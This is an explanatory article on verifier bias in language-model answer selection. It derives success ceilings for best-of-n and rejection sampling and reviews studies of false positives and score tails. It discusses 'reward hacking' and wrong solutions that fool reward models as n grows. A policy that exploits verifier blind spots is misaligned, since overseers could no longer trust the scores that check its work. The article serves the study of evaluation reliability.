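# Verifier bias in language-model reasoning: how reward models and verifiers can favour wrong answers

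## How does a verifier choose among sampled answers?

Verifier bias is the tendency of an automatic checker to give high scores to certain wrong answers for reasons that recur across problems. It became a practical concern because a common way to get better answers from a language model is to sample many and submit one. The model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so twenty requests to solve the same problem can produce twenty different solutions, some right and some wrong. Choosing among them raises accuracy without retraining, provided that the chooser can identify a right one. People are too slow to do this at scale, so a program usually does it.

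The *generator* is the model that writes the solutions. A *reasoning trace* is one sampled solution, including its written steps and final answer. A *verifier* is anything that scores or accepts a trace. A trace normally counts as correct when its final answer is right, even if one of its steps is wrong, but a program or proof has to be right as a whole.

The case for drawing many traces rests on *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled trace is correct. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers picked. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, reaches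 98% coverage on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, while the accuracy of submitting the most common answer stays near 43%. On easier grade-school problems, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports 100% coverage for the same model and 87% accuracy for the most common answer, with up to 10,000 samples per problem.

### Kinds of verifier

An *answer checker* is a program that extracts the final answer from a trace and compares it with a reference answer. It can grade a benchmark or a training run, but it cannot choose a solution to an unsolved problem because it needs the reference answer. A *test suite* runs a candidate program on prepared inputs and accepts it if the outputs match the expected ones. A wrong program passes if no test triggers the fault.

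The remaining kinds are themselves language models. An *outcome reward model* is trained to give one score to a whole solution. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step, and a rule such as multiplication then combines the step scores into one number. A *judge* is a language model prompted to say whether a solution is correct, and it needs no special training. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, classify all of these as proxies, whose validity depends on their training data and on how people use them. Most research on them has covered mathematics and closely related subjects, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes.

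Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built one of the first trained verifiers for mathematics, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a GPT-3 model on it to serve as the generator, stopping after two passes over the data because longer training made the solutions too alike. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect solely by whether its final answer matched the reference, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time the generator wrote 100 new solutions per problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier had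 more than 400 solutions to choose from.

In that experiment, a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning still got the label "correct", so the verifier learned from some bad reasoning marked as good. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier relied more on "relatively coarse heuristics" than on a thorough check of the solution.

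PRMs need labels for individual steps. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) paid people to read 1,560 model-written GSM8K solutions and mark the first step that contained a major mistake. They treated all earlier steps as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect.

### Selection rules

Suppose the generator produces five traces for one problem. Three end in the correct answer, 42, and have verifier scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The other two end in 36 and have scores of 0.93 and 0.40.

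| Rule | What decides | Answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Highest single score, 0.93 | 36 |
| Majority vote | 3 traces against 2 | 42 |
| Score-weighted vote | Total score of 1.95 against 1.33 | 42 |
| Rejection sampling, accepting 0.5 and above | First acceptable trace in the order listed, 0.70 | 42 |
| Rejection sampling, accepting 0.9 and above | The only acceptable trace, 0.93 | 36 |

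*Best-of-n* means sampling n traces and submitting the one with the highest verifier score. It works for any kind of output, but a single inflated score can make it choose a wrong answer. It also needs scores fine enough to separate the candidates. Kwok and colleagues found that ordinary judges, which grade in whole numbers, gave two competing Terminal-Bench attempts the same grade 27% of the time.

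A *majority vote* ignores the verifier and submits the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoned that many valid lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model from that year, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The method requires answers that a program can match and count, which rules out most proofs and long programs. It also fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong.

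The *score-weighted vote* adds up the verifier scores of all traces that share an answer. If trace *i* has answer $a_i$ and score $v_i$, the submitted answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracket is 1 if trace *i* gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) proposed it for cases where most traces go astray and a minority stays sound, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. In the example, the weaker 36 trace would have to score above 1.02 to overturn the vote, which a scale from 0 to 1 does not allow. Had 36 been the right answer, of course, best-of-n would have found it and both votes would have buried it. Rescuing a correct minority is what people want a verifier for in the first place.

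Uesato and colleagues found that using a verifier reduced errors on GSM8K. They drew 96 traces per problem from a fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters. A plain majority vote got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.8% for a vote weighted by an outcome reward model and 14.1% for one weighted by a process reward model. The weighted vote was also about one percentage point better than submitting the top-scored trace.

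*Rejection sampling* means sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. Since that may never happen, the procedure needs a fallback. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gave the generator up to ten attempts and used the last one if the verifier accepted none. Programmers use rejection sampling too when they let a model rewrite code until the tests pass.

Real systems mix these rules. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which began each problem with 384 attempted proofs. Two models then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the system revised its highest-ranked proofs and tried again. Up to three accepted proofs could enter a final round, where the system chose the one with the highest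 average score over 48 further judgments. The entry scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

### Coverage, error rates and precision

Take ten problems with ten traces each, and a verifier that accepts or rejects every trace. (A verifier that gives scores becomes one of these as soon as somebody sets a threshold.)

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
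| Accepted | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Rejected | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct traces that the verifier accepts, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong traces that it accepts, 12 of 60, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of accepted traces that are correct, 32 of 44, or 73%. The generator is right on 40% of single attempts, so the *verifier gain*, which is precision minus that accuracy, is 33 percentage points. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested verifier gain on 144 pairings of generator and verifier and found that it predicted well how much rejection sampling helps.

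The table does not show coverage, because coverage depends on how the correct traces are distributed across problems. The 40 correct traces give 90% coverage if they are spread over nine of the ten problems, but 40% if they all belong to four. In the second case, no verifier can select a correct trace for the other six problems, because none was sampled.

Precision depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. For a problem that the generator solves with probability *p*, and a verifier with true-positive rate τ and false-positive rate *f*, it is

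$$\text{precision} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Iyengar proves that a system which submits a random accepted trace can approach this value on a given problem but never exceed it, however many traces it draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had earlier made the same point about code, where more attempts do not lower the chance that a wrong program passes a weak test suite.

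*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers and judges mostly by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions on both sides. In one of those studies, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives (rejected correct answers) and no false positives (accepted wrong answers) on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A language model doing the same job had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

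Designers can make a verifier accept fewer wrong answers if they let it reject more correct ones. On a test set of 300 proofs, NVIDIA's rule of 16 unanimous judgments accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 meant accepting 17% of the wrong proofs and rejecting 59.4% of the correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues kept the strict rule because a correct proof that was rejected could come back in a later round, whereas accepting a wrong one ended the search.

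### Random and systematic error

Gupta and Joshi adopt a distinction from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the trace is correct. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on some other property of the problem or the trace, and it therefore repeats. Bias, in the sense relevant to selection, is systematic error. For example, a checker that rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) traced 93% of one answer checker's failures, on inputs it was meant to handle, to whitespace and punctuation. Verifiers can also accept wrong answers systematically. Egashira and colleagues give the examples of a verifier that passes any number close enough to the true one, or any answer containing a particular keyword.

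Repeating the judgment is a rough test of whether a verifier's mistakes are random or systematic, because only independent random mistakes tend to cancel out. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in a MATH-500 sample were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, which is far too much agreement for independent mistakes.

The panel in NVIDIA's system accepted 25 proofs on the 30 development problems, and a separate jury of language models gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one lost a point over a formality. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a conclusion that an explicit counterexample refutes, yet three NVIDIA models had each given it full marks eight times out of eight. These figures may overstate the panel's accuracy, since the jury also consisted of language models. On the olympiad proofs, the panel and the jury each awarded roughly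 32 points in total, two more than the human graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the human graders gave each proof one point out of seven. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification.

### Three meanings of "favouring wrong answers"

The phrase can describe three situations, which call for different remedies.

For a given problem, wrong traces may score higher on average than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that if a correct trace beats a wrong one less than half the time, keeping the better-scored of two traces already does worse than submitting a single trace. Selection only compares traces of the same problem, so an evaluation that pools all problems can make a verifier look better than it is if the verifier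 gives high scores to everything on the easy ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Iyengar found that a correct solution outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across the whole pool and 75% within a task.

Wrong traces can also score lower on average than correct ones and still get the highest scores, the *upper tail* from which best-of-n chooses. If the weaker 36 trace in the earlier example scored 0.10 instead of 0.40, the wrong traces would average 0.515 against 0.65 for the correct ones, but best-of-n would still submit 36. Yano and colleagues show that with bell-shaped score distributions, best-of-n eventually picks a wrong answer as n grows whenever the scores of wrong traces are more spread out than those of correct traces. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for wrong answers whose scores have a heavier upper tail. These are mathematical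 results about large n, so whether a particular verifier's scores have such a tail must still be measured.

Finally, the selected answer may usually be wrong because correct traces are rare, even if the verifier has no bias. If the verifier from the table, which accepts 80% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones, makes purely random errors on problems that the generator solves 5% of the time, then out of 100 traces it accepts, on average, 4 of the 5 correct ones and 19 of the 95 wrong ones. Its precision is 17%, more than three times better than picking blindly, and coverage with 100 independent traces would be above 99%, but most submitted answers are still wrong. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports this pattern in practice, with the verifier often ranking a wrong trace first on problems with few correct ones. Rarity and bias are hard to separate in such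 data, since the problems that a generator seldom solves may also be the ones that the verifier judges worst. The most repeatable improvements in that paper came from a stronger generator and from training the outcome verifier on geometry problems of the same kind.

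## How can a verifier that is usually right select wrong answers?

Most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, but *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that real verifiers rarely are. When a verifier is good but imperfect, the outcome depends on how rare correct traces are and which traces score highest. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, it classifies about four in five traces correctly, yet 81% of the traces it accepts are wrong.

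### The success formula

Iyengar derives the exact probability that a system with an accept/reject verifier submits a correct answer. For one problem, the system draws *n* independent traces and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. As before, *p* is the generator's accuracy on the problem, τ the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The probability that a trace is both correct and accepted is $a = \tau p$, and the probability that it is accepted at all is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$.

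Choosing at random among the accepted traces amounts to going through all the traces in random order and submitting the first that passes. For trace number *k* to be that one, and to be correct, two things must happen. The verifier must reject the *k* − 1 traces before it, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}$, and trace *k* must be correct and pass, which has probability *a*. Adding up over all positions gives

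$$S_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a(1-s)^{k-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The bracket on the right is the chance that at least one trace passes, and the fraction *a/s* is the verifier's precision on this problem. Drawing more traces raises the bracket towards 1 but doesn't change the precision, so the chance of success rises towards the precision and never exceeds it. For the verifier with τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

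| Samples | Success when p = 50% | Coverage | Success when p = 5% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 78% | 94% | 13% | 19% |
| 16 | 82% | over 99.9% | 19% | 56% |
| 64 | 82% | over 99.9% | 19% | 96% |

On the harder problem, going from 16 samples to 64 lifts coverage by 40 percentage points and success by less than one.

With a single sample, the verifier makes results worse because it rejects a tenth of the correct traces and there is no other sample to use instead. Iyengar found the same with a real verifier on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a software agent's single attempt at each issue through a model-based verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

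The ceiling can be hard to detect in experiments that draw few samples. Iyengar proves that accepting wrong traces changes the verifier's success rate by at most *n* times *f*. Suppose *f* is 1%, with τ still at 0.9 and *p* at 5%. With ten samples, the system succeeds 35% of the time, against 37% for a verifier without false positives, a gap that few experiments would detect. With a hundred samples, it succeeds 82% of the time, against 99% without false positives.

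Real judges can be much more lenient than the one in the table. Iyengar's MATH-500 sample used solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. A judge picked at random from the eight accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. The ceiling averaged about 72% across the problems.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averages over many problems can behave differently. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. This happens even though every attempt comes from the same distribution, because a system that stops at the first passing program finishes the easy tasks within a few attempts. Programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

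The verifier from the table shows the effect too. If half the problems have *p* = 50% and half have *p* = 5%, then 37% of submitted answers are wrong with one sample per problem and 49% are wrong with sixteen. The number of correct submissions also doubles, so whether the extra sampling is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of samples here is two. In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues compared curves for four models from 2023 and 2024. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

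The ceiling also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak generator. If a strong model's single attempts are right more often than the weak model's programs that pass the tests, the weak model can't match the strong one with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

### False positives, false negatives and their ratio

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a theorem about the two kinds of error. They consider best-of-n with a verifier that gives every trace a 0 or a 1 and breaks ties at random. (If every trace gets a 0, the system submits one of them anyway, which matters only when *n* is small.) Suppose first that the verifier accepts every correct trace but also some wrong ones. Success then converges to

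$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)},$$

which is below 1 and falls as *f* rises. Now suppose that the verifier never accepts a wrong trace but rejects some of the correct ones. Success then converges to 1, however many correct traces it rejects, so long as it accepts a few. False positives cap success, and false negatives only slow it down.

A verifier that rejects correct traces can delay success for a long time. With *p* = 5% and a verifier that makes no errors, a system needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of success. If the verifier rejects nine out of ten correct traces but still accepts no wrong ones, the system needs 598. A proof checker is the standard example of a verifier without false positives, and a system that uses one will eventually succeed if it keeps sampling. Stroebl and colleagues mention a theoretical exception, in which the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, but they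 don't know whether this happens in practice.

Each half of the theorem sets the other error to zero, and few verifiers are like that. The general formula, which Agrawal and colleagues give in their appendix, has the same ceiling as Iyengar's. It is easiest to read as odds. With enough samples,

$$\frac{\text{chance of a correct submission}}{\text{chance of a wrong one}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}.$$

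The verifier multiplies the generator's odds of a correct trace by τ/*f*, the ratio of the rate at which it accepts correct traces to the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the running example that ratio is 4.5. If τ drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the ratio halves. The ceiling then falls from 82% to 69% when half the traces are correct, and from 19% to 11% when 5% are. Doubling *f* to 0.4 would have the same effect. So false negatives only slow selection, without lowering the ceiling, if the verifier has no false positives.

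Reducing false positives first still makes practical sense, because the true-positive rate cannot exceed 1. If a verifier already accepts 90% of correct traces, raising that to 100% only increases the ratio from 4.5 to 5 and the ceiling at *p* = 50% from 82% to 83%. Cutting *f* from 0.2 to 0.02 instead increases the ratio to 45 and the ceiling to 98%.

Agrawal and colleagues report that on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from 2025, accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.4. After they retrained it to rank correct steps above wrong ones, it accepted 87% and 47%, a ratio of 1.9, so it became more selective even though it rejected more correct steps. GenPRM-7B accepted only 52% of correct steps and 26% of wrong ones. It had the lowest overall benchmark score in their comparison but the highest ratio, 2.0, just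 ahead of GPT-4o. These rates are for single steps, so they can't be used directly in a formula about whole solutions, but they suggest that a benchmark score that rewards accepting correct steps may be a poor guide to how well a model will select answers.

### Precision at the top of the score range

Most reward models give a score instead of a verdict, and each threshold on that score has its own true-positive and false-positive rates. The verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this curve and the generator's accuracy together determine the success of both rejection sampling and best-of-n on a given problem, so no other property of the verifier affects it.

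They let rejection sampling use a stricter threshold as the budget grows. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong traces both shrink towards zero, and success converges to a value set by their ratio among the highest scores, which is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point. Best-of-n converges to the same value, which is 100% if some correct traces score above every wrong one. Iyengar derives the best-of-n result differently, showing that success converges to the precision at the top of the score range, provided that precision has a limit.

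That precision can be much lower than the verifier's overall precision. Suppose a judge gives each trace one of three grades, and half of the traces are correct.

| Grade | Share of correct traces | Share of wrong traces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Poor | 10% | 80% | 11% |

If the system accepts any trace graded good or better, the verifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Best-of-n instead always selects an excellent trace over a good one.

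| Samples | Random choice among good and excellent traces | Best-of-n, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% |
| 16 | 82% | 57% |
| 64 | 82% | 50% |

With four samples, there is a 34% chance that at least one is graded excellent, so best-of-n usually selects a trace graded good, which is nearly always right. With 64 samples, at least one is almost certain to be graded excellent, so best-of-n almost always selects a trace with that grade, which is no more likely to be right than wrong.

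The two theories therefore agree. A fixed threshold holds both acceptance rates constant, so success levels off. Under best-of-n, the score a trace needs to win rises with every sample, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Success then rises or falls with precision. It cannot fall if higher scores always mean equal or higher precision. This condition means that the ROC curve never gets steeper as the false-positive rate grows. The judge above violates it because the traces it rates excellent are less likely to be correct than those it rates good.

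Early gains are therefore also a poor guide to later ones. In the example, going from one sample to two raises the success of best-of-n by 16 percentage points, even though success later declines. Dorner and colleagues prove that the results of rejection sampling up to any given budget are compatible with an eventual success rate of either 0% or 100%. If the curve is assumed to be well behaved, success cannot decline, but it could still end anywhere from its current rate to 100%. In one of their experiments, the small 2025 model Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to a GSM8K question, and different verifiers gave similar results at small budgets but diverged at larger ones.

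### Tail competition

Yano and colleagues describe best-of-*n* as a comparison between two maxima. If each trace is correct with probability *p*, then about *np* of *n* traces are correct and *n*(1 − *p*) are wrong. The system succeeds if the best score among the correct traces is higher than the best score among the wrong ones. Both maxima rise as *n* grows, so the effect of sampling more traces depends on which rises faster.

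When a verifier chooses between two samples, the result depends on typical scores. Selection affects accuracy only when one sample is correct and the other is wrong. If the verifier picks the correct one with probability θ in those cases, the expected gain in accuracy over a single sample is $p(1-p)(2\theta-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct. When the number of samples *n* is very large, typical scores matter little, and the result depends mainly on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers.

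If the scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the first comparison depends on the means and the second on the spreads. The largest of *m* draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is approximately $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. As *m* grows, even a slightly larger σ eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in μ. This gives four patterns.

| Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | Success as n grows | Limit |
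|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | Correct traces | Rises | 100% |
| Correct traces | Wrong traces | Rises, then falls | 0% |
| Wrong traces | Correct traces | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Wrong traces | Wrong traces | Falls | 0% |

If the verifier's scores for right and wrong answers are equally spread out, the top-scoring answer will almost always come from the group with the higher mean once *n*, the number of sampled answers, is large enough. Even when selection favours right answers, the chance of failure shrinks only like a power of *n* if the scores are bell-shaped, whereas it shrinks exponentially with a perfect verifier.

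In the second pattern, which best fits this section's question, correct traces score higher on average, and the first few samples help but later ones hurt. Yano and colleagues call this reward hacking, and about 71% of the cases in which they scored real solutions met its two conditions. The limit of 0% is a special case of convergence to the precision at the top, because when the wrong traces have the wider bell curve, the share of correct traces among those with a given score tends to zero as the score rises.

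To estimate where success turns, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal, using the same *n* for both groups:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

with *c* for correct and *w* for wrong. If *d* is the difference between the two means and *g* the difference between the two standard deviations, the solution is

$$n^* = e^{d^2/(2g^2)}.$$

Suppose the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation for correct traces is 1.0. If the standard deviation for wrong traces is 1.3, *n\** is about 259, but if it is 1.5, *n\** is about 7. Because the exponent contains squares, small errors in the estimated spreads produce very large errors in *n\**.

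The formula gives a first-order estimate of scale "rather than the exact optimizer", as Yano and colleagues put it. In their simulations, the success curves took the four predicted shapes and *n\** agreed well with the observed peak, but that agreement depends on the parameter values. If half the traces are correct and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.5, best-of-n peaks at five samples with a success rate of 65%, close to the predicted seven. With 1.0 and 1.3, direct calculation gives a peak of 71% at roughly 15 samples. The rate is still 64% at the predicted 259 samples, and it falls to the 50% of a single attempt only at about 3,000. *n\** can therefore be far above the best number of samples and still far below the number at which selection stops helping. Much of the error comes from the square-root approximation, which overestimates the typical highest score among a few hundred samples.

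The formula also leaves out *p*. A fuller version, which Yano and colleagues give but did not need for their stopping rule, counts each group separately:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln(np)} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln(n(1-p))}.$$

When half the traces are correct, this only doubles *n\**. When 5% are correct, the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 has no solution, because the best wrong score is typically higher from the start. Best-of-n still improves on a single attempt at first, but its accuracy never exceeds 12%, because no score is more than 2.7 times as common among correct traces as among wrong ones. The turnover point alone does not determine the peak accuracy.

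Finally, real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially in the tail, where there are few observations to check against. Iyengar used a small pilot to forecast the success rate of best-of-n on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 5 percentage points too high when it used the tails observed in the pilot, and 7 points too low when those tails were replaced with those of a bell curve.

### Which losses need bias?

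Random error is enough to produce a ceiling. The false-positive rate in the success formula is an average over all the wrong traces that the generator produces for a problem, so the ceiling does not depend on how the errors are spread among those traces. One verifier might accept each wrong trace with a probability of one in five. Another might always accept one particular wrong answer, which makes up a fifth of the wrong traces, and reject the rest. With independent samples, both have the same ceiling. The two differ only when someone judges the same traces again.

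How errors are spread across problems matters more. Suppose the generator solves every problem 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct traces. If the verifier also accepts 20% of wrong traces on every problem, success cannot exceed 19%. If it instead accepts all wrong traces on a fifth of the problems and none on the rest, its average false-positive rate is still 20%, but success approaches 100% on four-fifths of the problems and the overall ceiling rises to 81%. Systematic error like this does less damage on average than the same amount of random error, but on the affected fifth of problems success stays below 5% and more sampling does not help. Iyengar found a similar pattern in the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where the false-positive rate was zero for most problems and high for a few. Using a pooled error rate in the formula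 can therefore be badly misleading.

Random error can also make best-of-n decline from a peak. The judge with three grades might malfunction one time in ten and return "excellent" regardless of what it has read. Its top grade would then not indicate whether a trace is correct, and as *n* grows, best-of-n would fall back to the generator's own accuracy, as in the table, but not below it. More generally, if correct traces pass every threshold at least as often as wrong ones, best-of-n is never worse on average than submitting a single random trace, for any *n*.

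A verifier can do worse than picking a trace at random only if there is some score threshold that wrong traces pass more often than correct ones. Under Egashira and colleagues' definition, even this could be random error, since the verifier's scores might just be noisier for wrong traces. But a trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the spread of its scores must come from differences between the traces.

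A mixture of obvious and convincing mistakes is enough to create such a spread. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each of three groups: correct traces, which average 1; wrong traces with obvious mistakes, which average −0.33; and wrong traces with convincing mistakes, which average 3. If nine out of ten wrong traces contain obvious mistakes and the tenth a convincing one, wrong traces as a whole average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Their scores are then lower on average than those of correct traces but more spread out, and as *n* grows, best-of-n will almost always submit a convincing mistake.

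## Does selection get worse as more answers are sampled?

In theory, accuracy can rise, level off or fall as a verifier chooses among more traces, and researchers have reported all three. Accuracy does fall on some problems, but it is less clear how often and how far, because some of the evidence has more ordinary explanations.

The 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 chose better answers to GSM8K problems as the number of candidates grew to 400, and worse ones after that. They suggested that a wider search runs a growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These are ordinary mistakes that happen to score well, and a large enough sample will contain some. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, but at test time it ranked as many as 3,200. A kind of mistake that occurs once in a thousand solutions has about a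 10% chance of appearing in a set of 100, and will almost always appear in a set of 3,200.

Correct answers were still common near the top of the ranking even when the top-ranked solution had become less reliable. Cobbe and colleagues also tried choosing the answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, and with about the top thirty when there were 3,200.

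### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested their tail-competition theory on a far larger scale, using a public collection of model outputs from 2024 with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for formal proof. The generators are all old by now and include Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much weaker Pythia-12B. The six reward models that scored the responses are newer and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark. For each *n*, Yano and colleagues ran best-of-n on random draws from the 10,000 responses and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

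Coverage rose quickly with *n*, but best-of-*n* accuracy often rose more slowly, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the reward models, both on all the data and on the cases of reward hacking, where extra samples eventually lower accuracy.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 512 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
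|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 17.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 |

Across all the data, every doubling of the sample from 32 to 8,192 answers raised the accuracy of all four reward models, but the gains were small. With 256 times as many answers, the best of the four gained 6 percentage points and RM-RB2 gained less than 3. A fifth reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, showed reward hacking particularly often.

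Much of the collapse in the hacking cases may come from the way the experiment reuses its data. All the draws for a problem come from the same 10,000 responses. If no response repeats within a draw, a draw of 8,192 includes the pool's top-scored response 82% of the time, and that response then wins. So at the largest sample sizes, the result for each problem depends mostly on whether that one response is correct. The hacking cases stand out because extra samples did harm, so in these cases that response will usually be wrong.

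If the pool's top-scored response is wrong in every hacking case and accuracy is otherwise constant, a rough calculation has the Qwen3-1.7B reward model's accuracy falling from 15.8% with 512 samples to about 10% with 4,096 and 3% with 8,192. The measured figures are 10.3% and 3.7%, so most of that late fall could appear even if accuracy on fresh samples had stopped changing. The evidence for a real decline is somewhat stronger for RM-RB2, because its accuracy was already falling between 32 and 512 samples and the reuse of the pool accounts for only about half of that drop. The averages over all the data don't have this problem, because nobody picked those cases by their outcome.

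### Why the average kept rising

Judging by the scores alone, selection might get worse as more answers are sampled. The figures are for solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to MATH problems, and the spread is the standard deviation. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Spread, correct | Spread, wrong |
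|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 11 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-4B | 17 | 11 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Yano and colleagues give the same statistics for Llama's GSM8K solutions and Pythia's MATH solutions. Correct solutions had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and wrong solutions had the wider spread in 16. Both exceptions involve the Qwen3-4B reward model on MATH. Correct solutions had the higher mean on 89% of individual problems, and wrong solutions had the wider spread on about 80%. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-n would eventually fail on all of that 80%, but average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples.

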